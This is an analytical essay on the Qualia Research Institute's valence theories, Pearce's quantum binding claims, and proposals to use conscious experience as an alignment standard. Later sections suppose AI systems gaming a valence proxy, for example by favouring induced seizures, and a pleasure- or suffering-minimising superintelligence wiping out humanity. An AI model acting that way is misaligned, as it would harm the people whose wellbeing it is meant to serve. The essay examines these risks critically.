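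In December 2020 QRI was still working on the scoring algorithm. Gómez-Emilsson told the Centre for Psychedelic Research that a positive result would validate the symmetry theory but that a negative one would not invalidate it, because symmetry could appear in the brain in many other ways. This is too generous to the theory, because if QRI can keep trying new measures of symmetry after each failure, it will probably find one that correlates with pleasure by chance. When Johnson presented the theory on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021, readers complained about the shortage of evidence.

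Most of the evidence Gómez-Emilsson offered in 2020 came from other people's research. His favourite example was a 2019 study by Paul Dennison, who used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, on meditators in the blissful jhanas. One recording had clear rhythms at 5.6 Hz and 11.23 Hz, almost exactly double. Gómez-Emilsson thought this would be very surprising if the symmetry theory were false. But any repeating wave that isn't a sine wave has components at multiples of its basic frequency, so the second rhythm could just reflect the shape of the first.

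He also cited unusually coherent activity across a wide range of frequencies in EEG recordings of people who had taken 5-MeO-DMT, a powerful psychedelic. But he says people often describe the drug as either the best or the worst experience of their lives, and he expects terrible states to be highly coherent too. Researchers therefore can't use coherence to tell bliss from horror unless they also measure whether the rhythms are in harmony.

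Gómez-Emilsson's most promising test concerns the brain's pleasure centres. He and Johnson think these work like tuning knobs, and that activating them feels good only because it helps the whole brain synchronise. If so, stimulating a pleasure centre while preventing the synchrony should produce no pleasure, and creating the synchrony without involving the pleasure centres should feel good. Most rival theories predict neither result.

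Hospitals may already have suitable volunteers among people with epilepsy, because surgeons sometimes place electrodes inside their brains to find where seizures start. Pearce has drawn attention to one such patient, who had never had ecstatic seizures but had an ecstatic experience when doctors stimulated the dorsal anterior insula, a region deep in the side of the brain. A single case can't show whether the bliss depended on activity elsewhere in the brain, but electrodes in several regions could record whether those regions synchronised when it began.

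### What people report about drugs and pleasure

QRI's self-report research is better evidence that valence matters than that valence is symmetry. In an online survey, Gómez-Emilsson asked people with drug experience to rate particular substances on about 70 scales. He then used factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions underlying many answers, and found six. Three concerned feeling good: slow euphoria (calming and relieving), fast euphoria (energising and sociable) and "spiritual" euphoria (mystical and life-changing). When he limited the analysis to one dimension, that dimension was valence.

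People who volunteer for a drug survey may have enjoyed drugs more than most, and they answered from memory. Factor analysis can also find only the dimensions the questions cover. Still, it isn't surprising that drug experiences differ mainly in how pleasant they are. The three kinds of euphoria are more interesting, because a single-number valence meter would not show the differences between them. Gómez-Emilsson accepts that experiences can be mixed in this way, but thinks there is still an overall answer to whether someone is having a good time.

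Drug evidence also bears on his claim that a graduation day would feel meaningless to a student who had taken an opioid blocker. In the 2020 talk he pointed out that opioids injected into the brain feel good only at certain sites within the pleasure centres. This suggests that opioids alone are not enough to produce pleasure, but the graduation example requires that there be no pleasure without them. The example also requires that a day without pleasure would seem meaningless, but a student could feel flat at the ceremony and still be glad to have the degree.

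Doctors prescribe the opioid blocker naltrexone for alcohol dependence, so some people take it on important days. A proper experiment would give students either naltrexone or a placebo, without telling them which, and ask separately how much they enjoyed the day and how much it mattered to them. If naltrexone reduced their enjoyment but not how much the day mattered to them, the result would contradict Gómez-Emilsson's example.

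### Looking for superpositions in the brain

Pearce's explanation of phenomenal binding requires neurons in different parts of the brain to enter a quantum superposition together. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions in the brain would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds. The brain processes involved in thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second. Tegmark concluded that the brain can be treated as a classical system when explaining thought.

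On his website, HedWeb (2026), Pearce admits that most people would treat such short lifetimes as a refutation. He compares experience to a film that runs at quadrillions of frames per second, where each frame is one superposition. He puts the rate at about 40 frames per second in Orch-OR, the better-known quantum theory of consciousness that Roger Penrose helped develop. Penrose thinks superpositions collapse in the brain, while Pearce thinks they never collapse anywhere.

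The timing makes it hard to see what binding could accomplish. A nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, or a trillion femtoseconds, so a neuron's electrical state barely changes during one of Pearce's frames. All the signalling that neuroscientists can link to seeing or deciding spans vast numbers of frames. Pearce regards binding as the "computational superpower" of animal minds, which requires the frames to affect that signalling, but he hasn't explained how they could.

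Pearce proposes to settle the question with molecular matter-wave interferometry. In ordinary versions of this experiment, physicists send molecules through a barrier with several openings. Each molecule behaves as a wave that passes through more than one opening, and the molecules build up a striped pattern that wouldn't appear if each took a single path. Pearce wants to look for similar interference among neurons. He predicts that its structure will exactly match the person's experience, while a sceptic would expect only noise.

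To support his theory, Pearce would have to show that the superpositions in someone watching a red ball join the neurons for red, round and moving, and that they change when the experience does. Detecting interference in the brain would not be enough, because if quantum mechanics applies everywhere, as he believes, brief superpositions also occur in rocks and kettles. Pearce hasn't specified what a match between superpositions and experience would look like in the data. He says he won't believe his own theory until the experiment succeeds. In 2026 he was still calling the experiment a task for "tomorrow's" interferometry and asking whether anyone could think of an alternative.

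Gómez-Emilsson and Percy argue in a peer-reviewed paper for QRI's theory that closed regions of the electromagnetic field bind experience, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't report an experiment. Existing equipment can at least measure the brain's electromagnetic field. An obvious objection is that MRI scanners expose people to magnetic fields enormously stronger than the brain's own, yet their experience stays unified. A defender could reply that a steady field from outside needn't alter the boundaries of regions inside the brain. That reply would be more convincing if QRI could name a kind of field that would alter them and predict what the person would feel.

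### What AI performance shows about binding

Pearce and Gómez-Emilsson both think that phenomenal binding is useful for computation and that digital computers lack it. AI systems therefore provide a way to check the first claim. If some kind of thinking requires binding, computers should be bad at that kind of thinking.

In 2026, AI systems running on digital chips proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This is the kind of work a unified mind might be for, since a mathematician has to keep many ideas in mind at once and notice how they fit together. But unless these systems have bound experience, finding such proofs doesn't require it.

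Pearce conceded in 2026 that "Zombie AI now outperforms humans in most cognitive domains" and wrote that the latest advances had taken him completely by surprise. He is now wary of setting any upper limit on what a machine without experience could do. He gives the example of chess. Binding gives most people an advantage over someone who can see only one object at a time, but the program Stockfish beats everybody.

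The chess example also weakens Pearce's argument from brain disorders. HedWeb distinguishes phenomenal binding from functional binding, which is combining information so that a system can use it. Pearce criticises the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton for confusing the two. But patients who can't see movement, or can't see two objects together, have lost some functional binding, and that alone would explain why they struggle. If machines can have functional binding without phenomenal binding, these disorders don't show that phenomenal binding helps people function.

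Brains might still use phenomenal binding for tasks that computers do by other means. Johnson and Gómez-Emilsson have suggested that binding makes some computations more efficient, and AI's successes don't refute that. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than a data centre, but brains and chips differ in so many ways that the gap can't be attributed to binding. A fair test would compare two systems that differ only in whether they have bound experience, and nobody knows how to build such a pair.

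Pearce now puts most weight on his claim that digital machines can never investigate consciousness. He argues that they can't explore unfamiliar states of mind because they have no states of mind. If exploring a state means experiencing it, this follows trivially from his view that digital machines experience nothing, so it is no evidence that binding helps with anything else. If it means describing experiences accurately or predicting what a drug will feel like, AI systems can compete with humans and may be better at it. After asking several chatbots about the effects of the drug pregabalin, Pearce wrote that they could now discuss experience "more insightfully" than most humans.

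None of this settles whether AI systems feel anything. Proving a theorem is evidence of mathematical ability, and Pearce doesn't think consciousness depends on ability. He believes the roundworm *C. elegans*, with only 302 neurons, has a small unified mind, partly because it seeks out morphine and has opioid receptors like ours. He gives no weight to a chatbot's claim to be conscious, because chatbots learned to talk from the writings of conscious people. This is a good reason to distrust such claims, but it applies equally to a chatbot's denials.

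Pearce has suggested a more direct test. The Hogan sisters are twins joined at the head, with a bridge of tissue between their brains, and they appear to share some experiences. Pearce wonders whether a similar artificial bridge could connect a person to a digital copy of a brain and reveal whether the copy was conscious. If the person felt nothing new, the bridge might have failed. If the person did feel something, signals from the computer might have caused the experience in the person's own brain, as signals from a camera or microphone could, even if the computer had no experiences.

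## Using conscious experience as the standard for aligning AI

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue goals that are good for people. Developers mostly attempt it by training systems to follow instructions and respect what people want. Johnson and Gómez Emilsson suggest consciousness-first alignment, which means judging an AI's goals and effects first by the experiences they produce, and then by preferences or instructions. The proposal applies whether or not AI systems feel anything, because their actions will affect people and animals that do.

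### One value or many

In 2019 Johnson told the Future of Life Institute that AI safety contains three problems. The technical problem is to build an agent that stays predictable and safe while it improves itself. The political problem is that a good technical solution achieves nothing if the people in power don't use it. QRI works mainly on the philosophical problem, which Johnson put as "What are we even trying to do here?" He borrowed Bostrom's image of a Disneyland with no children, meaning a future full of technical marvels with nobody conscious to enjoy them. For example, if most people moved their minds into computers and the copies felt nothing, society might find it hard to go back.

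Part of the philosophical problem is how complicated human values are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, thinks they are also fragile. As Johnson described this view, the futures people would value fill a tiny region of a space with perhaps a thousand dimensions. A future that matched our values in nearly every respect but lacked freedom could be terrible. An AI's designers would therefore have to get a huge number of things right at once.

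Johnson proposed a "unity of value" thesis instead. He suggested that the things people value, such as ice cream, a just society and time with someone they love, may all have positive valence in common. He cited findings that eating chocolate activates the same brain regions as a religious experience. If he is right, a list of a hundred human values might reduce to one, and alignment would have an easier target than Yudkowsky believes.

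The brain evidence gives this only weak support. Shared activity suggests that chocolate and religious experience have something in common, which may well be pleasure, but that doesn't mean pleasure is all anyone values in them. Someone who campaigns for a just society usually wants fair treatment for strangers she will never hear about. Brain scans can't settle the disagreement, because Yudkowsky could accept that everything people value feels good and still say that a world containing only the good feeling had lost most of what matters.

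The podcast's host, Lucas Perry, asked whether the valence view ends with everything becoming hedonium, hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Johnson replied that he prefers continuity to "big unilateral moves", and Gómez Emilsson wanted to keep options open while people learn more about consciousness. Uncertainty is a good reason to wait, but if scientists confirmed the theory, that reason would disappear and Perry's question would need an answer.

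### What a measure of valence would add

Gómez Emilsson made a more practical case to the Future of Life Institute in 2020. He said that anyone trying to prevent bad futures needs a principled way to know whether an outcome is bad, or at least terrible. An aligned AI should be able to recognise a terrible state of consciousness even if nobody has ever been in it.

An AI that learns preferences from people's choices and answers could easily discover that they avoid burns and toothache. It would have much less evidence if a new drug or brain implant caused a kind of suffering that no one had described. A theory of valence could, in principle, predict that the state was bad before anyone endured it.

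People also don't always know what is making them feel bad now. In the 2019 episode, Gómez Emilsson described a conference talk where the audience became irritable without knowing why, until an organiser fixed a hiss in the microphone. A valence meter would have detected their discomfort, but someone would still have had to trace it to the hiss. An AI that let people compare the talk with and without the hiss would have learned from their preferences that it bothered them, so the example supports measuring valence only where such a comparison is impossible.

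Pearce argued that an AI can't satisfy everyone's preferences when they conflict. If 50 football teams each have fanatical supporters, no set of results can please them all. But if everyone's hedonic set-point were high enough, they could all enjoy gradients of bliss whoever won. A defeat might lower a supporter's mood from +95 to +80, which would still be far better than anything people feel today. Gómez Emilsson agreed that an AI can't satisfy all such preferences, and thought people would first need to resolve the conflicts within themselves.

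However, a supporter wants her team to win, not to feel wonderful when it loses. Designers who rely on preferences can also look for compromises, such as rules that every club accepts. Conflicts would return wherever resources were scarce, since people would compete over whose set-point to raise first. A measure of valence would help there by putting each person's gain or loss on a common scale, which is very hard to do with preferences alone.

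Johnson also suggested that if some computations are painful, engineers could try to run them in ways that don't involve consciousness. He imagined compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions) that would take account of how a computation feels on particular hardware as well as how fast it runs.

### From a measurement to a goal

A valence meter would show how someone feels. Johnson accepts that it wouldn't show what anyone ought to do about it. In HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025), Pearce defends a duty to end suffering. He argues that his own suffering is plainly bad for him and that, according to science, he isn't special, so suffering is bad for any sentient being. This is a reasonable argument for impartiality, but it doesn't imply that only feelings matter.

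A measure of pleasure that is good enough for doctors could also be unsafe as a target for a powerful AI, which might raise the measurement without producing the pleasure. Johnson described harmony among brain harmonics as "a very good proxy" for how pleasant it is to be a particular brain. An AI instructed to increase the proxy would search through all possible brain states, including ones that no researcher had tested. If synchrony raised the score, the AI might favour a generalised epileptic seizure, in which much of the cortex fires in step while the person is unconscious.

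Brain harmonics also have no obvious equivalent in a computer chip, and asking an AI what it feels may not help. In *The "talker–feeler gap"*, david_reinstein (2026) doubts that the part of an AI that people can talk to knows what would make a possibly sentient part of it suffer. QRI would like a theory that covers every kind of mind, but such a theory could have alarming results. Johnson's "pet theory" in 2019 was that human pleasure and pain might be a "rounding error" in a universe where most valence belongs to things like stars, black holes or the big bang. An AI that maximised total valence on this theory would have little reason to devote resources to people.

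Even with a perfect definition of a good outcome, engineers would still face Johnson's technical problem of making the AI pursue it. Pearce thinks that a sufficiently intelligent conscious mind would be kind without anyone making it so.

### Superintelligence with and without feeling

Pearce described three conceptions of superintelligence to the Future of Life Institute. The first is software that repeatedly improves itself. The second, which he associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is the complete fusion of humans with their machines. The third is the one Pearce expects, in which our biological descendants become superintelligent by rewriting their genes and putting AI on chips in their brains. He calls this full-spectrum superintelligence because such minds would understand states of consciousness as well as solve problems. In 2026 he wrote on HedWeb that it would include a rich,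 empathetic understanding of every sentient being's perspective.

Gómez Emilsson distinguishes power over one's surroundings from the ability to understand oneself and reality. He thinks a mind with superhuman understanding of consciousness would naturally share "the intrinsic values of consciousness". He worries that engineers will build systems with that power but without that understanding.

Pearce put a similar view to Yudkowsky in an exchange that he reproduces on HedWeb. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that digital machines could feel. No creature finds agony good and bliss bad, he said, so a superintelligence that could weigh every point of view from the inside would act in everyone's interests. Yudkowsky answered that superintelligences would know exactly how compelling pain feels to a person, but that this knowledge "does not send compulsion signals inside their own preferences".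 Pearce replied that his own feelings aren't connected to Yudkowsky's either, yet he would never harm Yudkowsky, because he knows that he himself isn't special.

Yudkowsky has the stronger argument here. Pearce's behaviour shows that knowledge can accompany kindness in someone who already wants to be impartial, but torturers also know that pain hurts and use that knowledge. A mind that literally felt other people's pain might be different. Pearce compares his imagined superintelligence to people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel touches that they see others receive. Someone would have to build it that way, though, and a mind that disliked sharing others' pain could cut the connection.

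Pearce doesn't expect digital machines to feel, so he instead proposes building unfeeling AIs that detect sentience and treat it kindly. In 2025 he wrote that engineers could do this reliably if they had a sound theory of consciousness and binding. Such a theory might help AIs detect sentience, but engineers would still have to train or design them to be kind. Pearce himself warns that zombie AI could design "ultra-suffering" without any insight into what it was doing.

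He has nevertheless long doubted that AI is the main threat to humanity. In 2020 he was more worried about nationalism and the warlike habits of "male human primates", and thought a catastrophic nuclear war this century highly likely. In 2025 he argued that machines with no access to experience are too ignorant to threaten all life, though he didn't want to play down other risks from AI. By 2026 he was calling most AI risks "moonshine", but he thought a few were so nasty that nobody should write about them.

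Pearce's argument from ignorance is hard to reconcile with his own remark that Stockfish beats everyone at chess without experiencing anything. Taking control from humans would require planning, persuasion and technical skill, and he would have to show that at least one of these depends on bound experience. In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, VanRullen (2025) argues that people who link AI consciousness to existential risk are confusing consciousness with intelligence, and that intelligence is what predicts the threat.

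### Utilitronium or gradients of bliss

If an AI did reliably maximise pleasure, it might not carry out Pearce's own proposal. Classical utilitarians want the largest possible total of pleasure minus suffering. Pearce thinks this commits them to a "utilitronium shockwave" (utilitronium is another name for hedonium), in which machines spread through space and turn everything they reach into pure bliss.

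His schematic scale shows why. Suppose each possible future except the one in the last row contains 1,000 equally long moments of experience, with feelings spread evenly over the range given. The future in the last row contains no experience.

| Future | Pleasure minus suffering | Suffering alone |
|---|---|---|
| −10 to +10, like human life now | 0 | 2,500 |
| +70 to +100 | 85,000 | 0 |
| +90 to +100 | 95,000 | 0 |
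| +100 throughout | 100,000 | 0 |
| No experience | 0 | 0 |

A classical utilitarian must prefer uniform bliss to gradients of bliss. Narrowing the gradients to a range of +90 to +100, an option Pearce mentioned in 2020, reduces the difference between the two but doesn't remove it. Gradients would have a practical advantage if blissful minds had to look after themselves, but Pearce accepts that they could leave that work to unfeeling AI.

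Pearce recommends gradients for other reasons. He told the Future of Life Institute that they are more "sociologically realistic" than a shockwave and would let people keep most of their existing values and preferences. His proposal therefore gives some weight to what people want as well as how they feel. He conceded that classical utilitarianism may not permit "this kind of messy compromise". In 2026 he suggested another compromise on HedWeb, in which a small archipelago of free societies on Earth would live on gradients of bliss while a hedonium shockwave spread through the rest of the cosmos.

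Pearce is a negative utilitarian, meaning he gives priority to preventing suffering. He says that as long as there is no suffering, he is relaxed about whether the future contains diverse pleasures or endless hedonium. Both therefore score zero in the right-hand column of the table, as does a universe with no experience. In 2020 Pearce said that he would press an "OFF button" that instantly ended Darwinian life, and that Buddha would too. At the end of the same conversation, he said he hoped for "a Buddhist AI".

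Pearce doesn't campaign for extinction. He argues that advocating it turns potential supporters into enemies, and that genetic reform is the only politically realistic way to end suffering. Gómez Emilsson added that a failed attempt to sterilise the world could make things much worse. These are good reasons for humans, who need allies and make mistakes, but they might not deter a superintelligence with the same ethics if it needed no allies and was confident of success.

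Pearce acknowledged in 2025 that a superintelligence with either a classical or a negative utilitarian goal would presumably wipe humanity out, and asked whether engineers couldn't add a rule against killing. Perhaps they could, but people's survival would then depend on that rule, which engineers couldn't derive from measuring valence.

### Personal identity and whom AI is for

The podcast guests also thought that an AI's goals could depend on where one subject of experience ends and another begins. They used three views named by the philosopher Daniel Kolak. Closed individualism is the common-sense view that each person is one lasting subject. Empty individualism is the view that each moment of experience is its own subject, so the person who wakes up tomorrow will be someone new. Open individualism is the view that all consciousness is a single subject living every life.

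Gómez Emilsson gave the example of a machine that offers to make a copy of you in exchange for a year of your life. If you want to be as happy as possible, whether you should accept depends on whose happiness counts as yours. A closed individualist would lose a year and gain nothing, because she would see the copy as someone else. An open individualist would count the copy's whole life as her own.

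The same reasoning affects whom AI should serve. If all consciousness is one subject, then "we are also the pigs in factory farms", as Gómez Emilsson put it, and an AI that served only humans would neglect most of that subject's life. Perry connected this to a survey that the physicist Max Tegmark ran after publishing *Life 3.0*. Respondents preferred futures in which humans flourish alongside AI. A future in which AIs replace humanity as its worthy descendants ranked only fifth. Perry thought people would answer differently if they learned to question closed individualism. But people can want their children to live, or care about a pig because it is suffering, without a theory of identity.

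Views about identity could also change how an AI weighs suffering against happiness. Gómez Emilsson argued that if empty individualism is true, a moment of agony is the whole of someone's existence, and no later joy can compensate that subject. An open individualist might accept the agony for much greater happiness later, because the same subject would experience both. Pearce is sympathetic to open individualism but struggles to accept it. In 2025 he wrote that a person's experiences five minutes from now are not the same as the present ones, and asked in what deeper sense they belong to one subject.

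Gómez Emilsson's main practical hope for open individualism is that it would help people cooperate, since people who believe they are all one subject have little reason to cheat one another. But someone could pretend to believe it and take over a trusting society from within. Johnson told the Future of Life Institute that open individualism also leaves no way to punish free riders. He added that empty individualism has a similar problem within one life, because a person has no obvious reason to cooperate with a future self who is somebody else. Gómez Emilsson suggested developing technology to detect how people experience identity, but he said he had yet to see a credible solution.

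### Consciousness against replicators

Gómez Emilsson's broadest ethical framework sets consciousness against *pure replicators*. A pure replicator uses all its resources to copy itself, whatever experiences it causes. In *The Universal Plot* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2017), he wrote that there were encouraging signs that it was not too late to prevent pure replicators from taking over. He told the Future of Life Institute in 2020 that humans are not pure replicators, because we care at least about our own experience. Evolution used that concern to get our genes copied.

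He presents the framework as the last of four stages in ethical thinking. People begin by seeing a battle between good and evil, and then notice that hardly anyone sets out to be evil. Some conclude that good and evil balance each other and that nobody should worry too much about suffering. Others realise that some societies and ideas help people flourish more than others. At the fourth stage, people hold that things matter only through their effects on experience, and they watch for replicators that exploit human motives to spread. He would like to build this outlook into an AI.

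Judging outcomes by conscious experience reveals a danger that an AI guided by preferences might miss. Companies could keep buying useful software agents that copied themselves, and every customer could be satisfied, while resources steadily moved from beings that feel to machines that don't. But Gómez Emilsson accepts that conscious beings can't simply give up replication, since those that never reproduce will lose out to things that do. He wants a balance that is good for conscious beings and stable against defectors, but he hasn't said how much copying that would allow. Hedonium, matter in uniform bliss, would be especially vulnerable because it would do nothing to defend itself.

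### Interest from AI developers

It is unclear whether any AI developer has tried using valence as a standard. The closest sign of interest is *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, May 2026), a paper on AI for human flourishing. Researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote it with others including Shamil Chandaria, who joined QRI's advisory board in 2021. But people can study flourishing without believing that valence is its only ingredient or that valence can be measured, and a paper by some of a company's researchers doesn't commit the company to its ideas.
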